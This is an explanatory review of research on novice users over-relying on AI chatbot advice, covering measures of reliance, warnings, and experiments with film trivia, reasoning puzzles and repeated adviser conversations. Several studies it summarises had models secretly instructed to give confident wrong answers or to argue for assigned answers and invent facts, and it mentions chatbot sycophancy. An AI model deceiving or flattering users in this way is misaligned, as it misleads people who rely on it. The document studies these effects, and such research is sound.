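# Over-reliance on AI chatbot advice among novice users, and whether warnings and training reduce it

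## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice from an AI system. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT answer typed questions using a large language model, software that has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next word. Some of their answers are wrong. People ask chatbots about symptoms, contracts, homework and computer code, usually because they do not know the answer themselves, so they may not notice a wrong one.

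Researchers have tried many remedies, including warnings, statements of how sure the system is, links to sources, and training. An experiment testing a remedy needs to count both the wrong answers people accept and the right answers they reject. If it counted only accepted wrong answers, a remedy that made people ignore every answer would appear to work, even though those people would lose all the right answers too.

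### Reliance, trust and two kinds of novice

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Appropriate reliance requires discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how much a person trusts the AI overall. Calibration is how closely a person's trust in answers, or a system's stated confidence in them, matches how often they are right. A person who feels 70% sure about each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about 70 are right, even without knowing which 70.

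Reliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which is roughly the attitude that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could get hurt. Either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

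The data also show a difference between trust and reliance. In the experiment for *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A remedy that lowers trust on a questionnaire may therefore change behaviour little. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) further divide the process into skepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. Someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured the skepticism or verification that was supposed to influence it.

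The word "novice" can also mean either someone who knows little about the topic (a subject novice) or someone who knows little about how AI systems behave (an AI novice). A doctor using a chatbot for the first time is an AI novice with plenty of medical knowledge, while a programmer who uses one daily may be a subject novice when asking about a rash. Most of the evidence concerns subject novices. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice of all kinds and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. When researchers recorded participants' skill with AI at all, they mostly asked participants to rate themselves.

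A single sample can mix AI novices with regular users. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave crowd workers hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Before seeing any advice, the participants got 36% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. About 19% of them used chatbots daily, and about 30% used them rarely or never.

### Automation bias, and what a chatbot adds

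Much of this vocabulary is older than chatbots. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two failures, misuse and disuse of automation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) equate these with over-reliance and under-reliance in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*. Lee and See described misuse as relying on a machine in ways that violate the assumptions it depends on, and disuse as rejecting capabilities it has. They also argued that trust influences reliance most when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of using one's own judgement and checking. Raees and Papangelis connect it with the belief that the system is superior.

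Writing style, which readers normally use as a clue to accuracy, is an unreliable guide to a chatbot's advice. Blanchard and colleagues point out that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Longer explanations do not necessarily make errors easier to spot. Earlier work that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) draws on found that readers of long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

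Ibrahim and colleagues list further features of chatbot conversation that can encourage over-reliance: follow-up questions, expressions of empathy, citations and an assertive tone, all of which people associate with a helpful or expert human, and sycophancy, the models' tendency to agree with what the user already believes. Because one program answers questions on every subject, good answers about cooking may also encourage confidence in its answers about tax. How much each of these contributes is much less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues were writing a position paper, and they acknowledge that broad empirical evidence of harm from over-reliance is still missing, partly, they say, because there is a lack of good ways to measure it.

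Over-reliance is hard to measure in real conversations. A user may accept half of an answer, ask again, and end up with a plan that can't be traced to one piece of advice. Some questions, such as whether to leave a partner, may have no right answer to compare with, so over-reliance in the sense used here has no clear meaning. In such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking whether the person got the outcome they wanted. Experimenters mostly avoid these problems by using questions with a known answer and a single piece of advice. This makes over-reliance easier to measure, but the situation is simpler than everyday use.

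### Answering before seeing the advice

Experiments usually use an answer-first design, in which a participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and may then revise the answer. Psychologists had long used this design to study advice between people, under the name judge-advisor system. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a version of it and 4 showed the question and the advice together (some papers did both).

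Participants answer once before seeing the chatbot's advice partly so that researchers can distinguish influence from agreement. With only the final answer, researchers could not tell whether a participant who gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot was misled by it or would have made the same mistake without help.

The other reason, Bo and colleagues argue, is that crowd workers who see the advice alongside the question have little incentive to engage with the problem, which can push over-reliance artificially high. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly argues for having people form their own prediction first, because otherwise they may anchor entirely on the AI's recommendation and never consider what they would have thought. Someone who has already chosen option B will at least notice that the chatbot recommends D.

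Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object to this design on the grounds that many real decisions involve no independent first attempt and that people may cling to their first guess simply because they made it. For both reasons, answer-first experiments probably understate how readily people accept advice when they go straight to a chatbot, as novices in a subject presumably often do. The design does suit students who try a problem and then check their answer, which is the case Bo and colleagues had in mind.

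### The formulas

Five measures cover most of the experiments.

| Measure | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-reliance | wrong advice accepted | wrong advice shown |
| Under-reliance | right advice rejected | right advice shown |
| Relative AI reliance | cases where the first answer was wrong, the advice right and the final answer right | all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right |
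| Relative self-reliance | cases where the first answer was right, the advice wrong and the final answer right | all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong |
| Weight of advice | final estimate − first estimate | advice − first estimate |

Researchers can compute the over-reliance and under-reliance rates in any design because they don't have to collect a first answer. But these rates include people who would have given the chatbot's answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues proposed the two relative ratios to avoid this problem. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer despite wrong advice. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

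In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people, each of whom judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right on half of them. Among participants who saw only the advice, relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance 29.6%. Because there were only two possible answers, every disagreement between person and AI falls into one of the two ratios. The figures therefore mean that when people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time if it was right and 28.1% of the time if it was wrong. They mostly kept their own answer, and the quality of the advice made almost no difference. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. A second group also saw the words that had weighed most in the AI's verdict. They switched 38.9% of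 the time when the AI was right and about 31% of the time when it was wrong, so they distinguished good advice from bad somewhat better.

Bo and colleagues express this comparison as a ratio, the rate of switching to helpful advice divided by the rate of switching to unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often, and a higher ratio means that they are better at telling the two apart. For the hotel reviewers who received only the advice, the ratio is about 1.05.

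Measures of over-reliance with the same name can count different cases. On the law school questions, Bo and colleagues count it as over-reliance when someone switches from one wrong option to another because the chatbot suggested it. The ratios of Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because the person was wrong from the start. This difference can matter a good deal when a question has five options.

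Weight of advice measures how far people move a numerical estimate towards the advice they receive. If a person first guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, hears 600 from the chatbot and settles on 550, the weight of advice is (550 − 400) / (600 − 400), or 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure can produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess. One participant in the study by Bo and colleagues moved from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3, and the researchers excluded such outliers. The measured rate of reliance also depends on the threshold used. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if any shift towards it counts, but in 32.7% if only near-total adoption counts. Weight of advice alone does not show whether the advice was good.

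### Why less over-reliance can mean worse answers

Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish the quantity of reliance, which is how often people follow the AI's advice, from its quality, which is whether they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. For example, if an AI answers seven of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, a person who follows seven of its answers could score anywhere from 40% to 100%. They would score 100% if they rejected only the three wrong answers, and 40% if they rejected three right ones. Someone who chose at random which three to reject would score 58% on average.

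Final accuracy alone is not enough to judge a remedy. In one hypothetical case, two kinds of explanation each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow the AI on 30% of questions and choose those questions as well as possible. With the second, they follow it on 90% of questions, and every time they reject its advice, they are wrong to do so.

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 72 of the right answers (90%) and 16 of the wrong ones (80%). The user rejects the other 12 answers and works those questions out another way, which may lead back to the chatbot's answer. The user gets 40% of these questions right, which adds 4.8 right answers on average, for a total of 76.8.

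Suppose the user now sees a general warning, and it cuts acceptance of right and wrong answers alike by a quarter. This could be a standing warning, which is a fixed line in the interface such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", or an in-answer reminder, which is a general caution that the chatbot writes into each reply. Suppose instead that the user sees a targeted warning, which marks a particular answer, or part of one, as doubtful, and accepts 70 right answers and 8 wrong ones.

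| | No warning | General warning | Targeted warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 54 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Right after rejecting the advice | 4.8 | 13.6 | 8.8 |
| Total right | 76.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 |

The general warning lowers over-reliance by 20 percentage points, but the user also gets 9.2 fewer questions right. The warning would look like a success in a study that reported only the drop in over-reliance. The user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accepts right answers 1.125 times as often as wrong ones both before and after the warning. With the targeted warning, that ratio rises to about 2.2 and accuracy goes up by two points.

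Whether the general warning improves users' scores depends on how often the chatbot is right. Users who set aside the chatbot's answer get the question right 40% of the time, so each right answer they newly set aside lowers their score by 0.6 on average, and each wrong one raises it by 0.4. If the chatbot is right with probability p, cutting acceptance by a quarter changes the expected score per question by −0.225p × 0.6 + 0.2(1 − p) × 0.4. With these numbers, the warning helps only when p is below about 0.37.

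Whether a general warning helps depends just as much on the user. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the warning helps only when users are right more than about 82% of the time after rejecting its advice. Few novices in the subject would manage that, although they are the people such warnings are supposed to protect, because they are the least able to find the right answer themselves.

Accepting every AI answer would have scored 80, more than any column in the table. For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when person and AI together do better than either alone, and even the targeted warning fails that test here. The result depends on what happens after a rejection. On questions with one right and one wrong option, where rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other, the three totals become 76, 62 and 82. The targeted warning then passes the test,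 and the general warning lowers the total even more than before.

These totals count every error as equally harmful, which is often wrong for medical or legal advice. In the example, the general warning removes 4 errors that come from accepting the chatbot's answer and adds 13.2 that come from rejecting it. The warning would still do more good than harm if an error from accepting were more than 3.3 times as harmful as one from rejecting. That might be true if accepting a wrong answer meant taking a dangerous dose, while rejecting a right one meant only an unnecessary call to a pharmacist.

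## Film trivia and reasoning puzzles: how uncertain people accept wrong answers

The measures above count only whether people accept or reject the advice, so they leave out the option of saying "I don't know." For a subject novice, this is often the best response, because someone who admits to not knowing may go on to ask a pharmacist or look the matter up, while accepting a wrong answer leaves little reason to keep looking. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still say "I don't know" when a chatbot is available. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

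### Six questions about films

The five experiments had 3,132 participants in total, all recruited online. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants typed their answers and could decline any question. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would probably invent something. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which got the questions wrong almost every time, and never showed participants the model's name.

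In the opening experiment, with 314 people, one group answered alone and the other could send any question to the model before answering. People without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with 310 new people and recorded answers, three per question, one of which appeared at random when a participant asked. This time the figures were 44% and 3%. One recorded answer gave the pirate ship in the Asterix films a boar's head, another a crocodile and another a wolf. (The answer key has a sea monster or a griffin.)

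The remaining experiments kept the recorded answers but paid participants in half of the groups 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and gave nothing for declining. The researchers also asked for confidence ratings in one experiment, replaced these with a reminder of the payment rule at every question in another, and displayed the AI's answer automatically in the last.

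| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live model | no | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Recorded answers | no | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Confidence ratings | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence ratings | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Payment reminders | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
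| Payment reminders | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Wrong answers rose from about 45% of all questions to about 89%. Part of that rise came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. But right answers also fell by two thirds, so the advice must have led people to get some questions wrong that they would have got right without it.

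People with access to the AI seem to have copied nearly all of its answers. Two of the 18 recorded answers appear to match the answer key (a green turtle, and a white uniform, which the key accepts), so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 11%. The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

People with AI were also far more confident. Without AI or payment, people rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and accuracy was 10%. These ratings come from a single experiment, and asking people to rate their confidence may have encouraged guessing, since people without AI declined to answer much less often in this experiment than in the others.

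Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. When it appeared automatically, unpaid participants declined 1% of the questions, about the same as when they had to request it. This matters because search engines and writing programs increasingly display AI answers that users didn't request.

### What payment changed

Under the payment rule, a guess is worth making only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore expected payment to make people decline more often. They also preregistered the prediction that AI access would weaken this effect, but none of the three experiments supported it. Payment raised the share of declined questions by a few percentage points, with or without AI, and some of these increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

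Payment had a clearer effect on the use of advice. In the experiment with confidence ratings, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when paid and 5.44 when unpaid. With payment reminders, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. Paid participants with AI also got more questions right. When the advice appeared automatically, they got 14% right, compared with 7% for unpaid participants, so some people must have read the advice and rejected it.

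Even so, people with money at stake lost more when they had access to AI. In the experiment with reminders, the payment rule implies an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

Because almost all the advice was wrong, these experiments can't show whether payment made people better judges of advice or only less willing to take any. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked answers up elsewhere, which the paid groups had more reason to do.

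### Reasoning puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

Experiments that mix right and wrong advice can measure how well people tell the two apart. Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as an external "System 3". They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation, cognitive surrender. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as with a calculator.

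Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

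The experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and confidence was not reliably lower among people assigned more wrong advice.

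The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. The wrong advice was always the mistake that people tend to make unaided, and participants did not give their own answer before they could see the advice, so the figure includes people who would have made that mistake anyway. Access to the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points on the puzzles with wrong advice, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If access made no difference when they did not consult it, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did. As a rough estimate, then, about 27 of every 80 people who followed wrong advice would have solved the puzzle alone, and the others would have got it wrong anyway. By the same method, right advice raised accuracy by about 46 points.

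This also weakens the label "cognitive surrender", which is supposed to mean that people stop thinking. Shaw and Nave infer it from the answers people submit, so someone who worked on the puzzle for two minutes, made the usual mistake and then had the chatbot confirm it would count as having surrendered.

### Hurry, reward and feedback

In an experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. In another, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. In both experiments, everyone had the chatbot for all but one puzzle, placed at random, which shows how well they did alone. The last column below divides the first rate by the second, so 1 again means no discrimination.

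| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.2 |
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 1.1 |
| 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.9 |
| No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 1.1 |
| Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.6 |

Four of the five groups followed right and wrong advice at similar rates. The statistical test gave no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selective people were, even though the hurried group's ratio was below 1. The time limit did lower accuracy generally, from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot.

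Reward and feedback together made people better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice slightly more often and wrong advice much less often, whereas a general loss of trust would have made them follow both less. Shaw and Nave did not test reward and feedback separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from learning that the chatbot makes mistakes. In the film experiments, where people got money but no feedback, wrong answers remained very common.

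People in the reward group also became much better at the puzzles, solving 64.2% without the chatbot, compared with 42.4% in the control group. They may have rejected wrong advice more often because they had worked out the right answer, without having learned anything about how to judge a chatbot. Wrong advice still left them 18.7 percentage points below their own unaided accuracy, while the control group was 11.7 points below its own. Each person attempted only one puzzle unaided, so the difference between these drops could easily be chance, but there is no sign that wrong advice did the reward group less harm.

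### Who resisted

Shaw and Nave combined all their data, covering 1,372 people and 9,593 answers, and looked at the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and got wrong advice. People gave the chatbot's wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases. In 19.7% they rejected it and solved the puzzle, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. With reward and feedback, the share who gave the chatbot's answer fell to 57.9%.

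Trust in AI, which participants rated on three questionnaire items, was the strongest predictor of whether they copied the wrong answer or corrected it. A person one standard deviation above average in trust had about 4.4 times the odds of copying it. The odds of copying fell by about half with each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They fell by nearly two thirds with each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which Shaw and Nave measured with a two-minute test.

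Of trust, fluid intelligence and need for cognition, only trust predicted following the chatbot in both the laboratory experiment and the timed experiment. Fluid intelligence predicted resistance to wrong advice in the laboratory but did not predict following in the timed experiment, and need for cognition did not reliably predict following in either. Participants filled in the questionnaires after the puzzles, so their trust ratings may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot. None of these traits is the same as knowing the subject or knowing how chatbots fail, so the results are weak evidence about people who lack either kind of knowledge.

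### Why people accept the answer

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a ready-made answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their confidence data fit this poorly. If only the threshold had dropped, people would have given answers they felt less sure of, and average confidence would have fallen, but it rose by 46 points. The threshold was also already low, since unpaid people without AI answered 83% of the questions in that experiment while feeling about 30% sure on average. A simpler explanation is that the advice made people feel sure, so they answered. The experiment can't show whether this is right, because people rated their confidence after responding, and giving an answer may itself make people surer of it. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that the mechanism is unresolved.

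Both teams also favour some version of the idea that people take fluency as a sign of accuracy, but neither tested it. All the advice in the film experiments was in a model's ordinary confident prose, and every wrong answer in the puzzle experiments came with a confident explanation. A test would have to present the same wrong answer in both polished and clumsy prose.

A desire to save effort explains the puzzle results better than the film results. Reward and feedback raised unaided accuracy on the puzzles by more than 20 points, so people had evidently not been trying as hard as they could, and copying an answer is easier than working one out. On the film questions, saving effort might explain why people didn't search their memories, but it doesn't explain why they answered at all, since leaving the box blank takes even less work than copying. The effect of the time limit also gives this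 explanation little support. People with a 30-second limit consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles and people with unlimited time on 53.9%, although opening a chat uses up some of the 30 seconds.

The remaining explanation is that people reasonably expect the AI to be right. Whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could know at the time, and participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the model gets wrong. Someone who believes that a chatbot is right three times out of four should copy its answer even when a wrong answer costs 10 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore seem mistaken to argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, their design rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Neither team reports how often participants expected the chatbot to be right.

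Expecting the chatbot to be right probably doesn't fully explain why people followed it, though. If people had fully believed in the advice, payment for accuracy would have given them no reason to consult the chatbot less often, but they did consult it less. Shaw and Nave make a related argument from their feedback condition, in which people saw the chatbot fail and still followed most of its wrong advice. This evidence is limited because seven puzzles offer only a few chances to catch an error, and people might learn more from repeated conversations. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a system with a better record than one's own can be the best policy.

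It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI, because neither team included a group that got the same wrong answers from a person or a web page. A confident stranger might have had the same effect. Capraro told IBM Think, an IBM publication, that the behaviour looked "less like integrating a second opinion and more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". He was comparing it with older research in which people move only part of the way towards a human adviser's opinion. But that research concerns estimates, which people can average, unlike answers such as a scooter or a Fiat 500.

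### Whether the choice of questions exaggerates the harm

The researchers chose the questions in the film experiments because the AI fails on them, so the drop from 27.5% to 9.2% would be a badly misleading estimate of how much harm chatbots do in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues don't offer it as one. In July 2026 they put the same six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on Monica's vehicle (a blue Toyota Aygo) but were often right about the rest. ChatGPT-5.5's answers match the key on five of the six. Someone who copied all of them would have scored 83%, about three times what people managed alone, and would have been right to answer those five instead of saying "I don't know".

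The puzzle experiments included correct advice as well as wrong advice, so they allow a rough estimate of how often a chatbot must be right for access to improve people's scores. In the laboratory experiment, access raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 when the chatbot was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, access would improve their scores as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Even when the chatbot was wrong on half the puzzles, people with access scored slightly higher (about 51%) than people without it (about 46%).

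The film experiments measure what happens when the advice is wrong, so estimates of how often it is wrong must come from other sources. A stronger objection is that people might treat a wrong answer differently if most of the other answers were right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. But their participants never learned which answers were wrong, so bad advice could lower their trust only if they recognised some of the errors themselves. A chatbot that is usually right might well earn more trust, which would make its occasional errors harder to catch.

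Participants knew very little about these films, which probably does inflate the effect. Hardly anyone would defend their view on the colour of a cartoon turtle against a confident answer. People who know the subject may be better at resisting wrong answers, as medical students were in an experiment on warnings, where most kept their own diagnosis. The film questions may be more realistic for subject novices, because a model is likely to invent answers where there are few written sources, and novices will find those answers hardest to check.

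## Whether people notice an unreliable assistant over time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn over five conversations how reliable a chatbot is. People learned this when the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, they followed an assistant that had been wrong every time about as often as one that had been right every time.

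### Four conversations to build a record

In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated how sure they were of each answer. The questions were hard enough that students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants then exchanged text messages with an adviser about five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent facts. The instructions to participants included a general caution that the adviser "may not always be correct".

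Over the first four conversations, the assistant established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its side.

Each participant felt very sure of their answers to the first four questions, two of which were correct and two incorrect. An assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, people could tell the two assistants apart only by the quality of their arguments.

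The table shows the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the final conversation, grouped by the adviser's record in the first four. A "hint" is a one-line message that states an answer without arguing for it.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI conversation | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI conversation | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
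| 3 | AI conversation | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI conversation | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | AI hint | yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | AI hint | no | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI conversation | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human conversation | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first experiment had 123 participants, and the second, run at a different time, had 128. Both ended on a question that the participant felt very unsure about, where people are easiest to sway. The third experiment, with 420 people, assigned feedback at random and ended on a question that the participant had answered correctly and felt about 95% sure of, so every switch on that question was a case of over-reliance. With feedback, 67% of people switched if the assistant had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

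Feedback protected people only when their assistant had a bad record. When the record was good, feedback made people easier to mislead. With feedback, 67% gave up a right answer, compared with 38% without it. Each group had roughly 40 to 60 people, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. People had learned how much to trust the assistant in general, which doesn't help them recognise the occasional wrong answer from an assistant that is usually right.

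The final advice in the first experiment was right for about half the participants, so that experiment also tests whether people can tell right advice from wrong. People switched to right advice 76% of the time and to wrong advice 82% of the time, which is not a reliable difference. Their accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

### Resisting an error without distrusting the assistant

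People without feedback resisted some of the wrong advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But in the fifth conversation, they followed the assistant that had always been wrong as readily as the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

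Even this resistance depended on people feeling sure of their first answer. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that right advice was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than wrong advice among people who felt 90% sure, but only about one point more persuasive among people who felt 50% sure. Participants felt at least 90% sure of only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People new to a subject will rarely feel that sure about what they ask a chatbot.

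Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability initially answered more questions on that subject correctly, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which fits Shaw and Nave's results with puzzles.

People's opinions of the assistant were sometimes more accurate than their behaviour. In the second experiment, without feedback, they rated the always-wrong assistant as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. In the first experiment, people who had seen the assistant fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still switched to its final answer. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure people felt about the final question.

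These participants also couldn't tell why the assistant was wrong. They rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them.

### Whether trust is only ever lost

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, 83% of people sided with the AI when it disagreed with them in the first conversation. After four conversations in which it had been right, 90% did, an increase that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, which gave people no feedback, reliance was high from the start and showed no clear trend.

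The evidence that trust starts high is good, at least for questions like these. The evidence that people don't gain trust is weaker, because a rate of 83% can't rise much. The third experiment left more room for an increase, since only about 44% of people switched after conversations without feedback, whatever the assistant's record. With feedback, a good record raised that figure by 23 points and a bad record lowered it by the same amount. People seem able to gain trust as well as lose it if they don't already accept nearly everything.

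### Bare hints and human advisers

The film and puzzle experiments could not separate the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of the prose around it. The hints in the third experiment help separate them, because they stated an answer without arguing for it. A hint giving the wrong answer persuaded 17% of people in the final conversation, while a conversation arguing for that answer persuaded 42%. So people were not simply deferring to an AI's verdict, and much of the effect came from the argument. Feedback lowered reliance on hints with a bad record too, which suggests that people were learning whether a source tends to be right, without having to build rapport with it.

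The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers. Of the 386 participants, recruited online, 263 made the decisions and the rest served as advisers. The AI was now GPT-5, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the gap was wider, at 83% for the AI and 50% for the human.

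This is weak evidence that people would trust a chatbot over a human expert. The human advisers were other participants, who knew no more than the people they advised. They argued for assigned answers, which differed from their own first choice about half the time. Their messages were typically a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI.

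People may also have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the advice came from a human. In the final conversation, they accepted a human's right answer 65% of the time and a wrong one 33% of the time, a ratio of about 2. For the AI, the figures were 78% and 63%, a ratio of about 1.2. The statistical test did not establish that the two ratios differ, but the pattern makes sense if a language model defends wrong answers more convincingly than lay people do.

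All the participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and nobody in any of the four experiments earned money for correct answers. A more serious limit is that the researchers instructed the models to argue a side. An ordinary chatbot makes mistakes without such instructions and may back down when a user objects. Even these models backed down in 4% of conversations, almost always when they were defending a wrong answer.

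### What over-reliance looks like on the screen

Counting switched answers does not show what people were doing when they accepted an error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people from two universities as they worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

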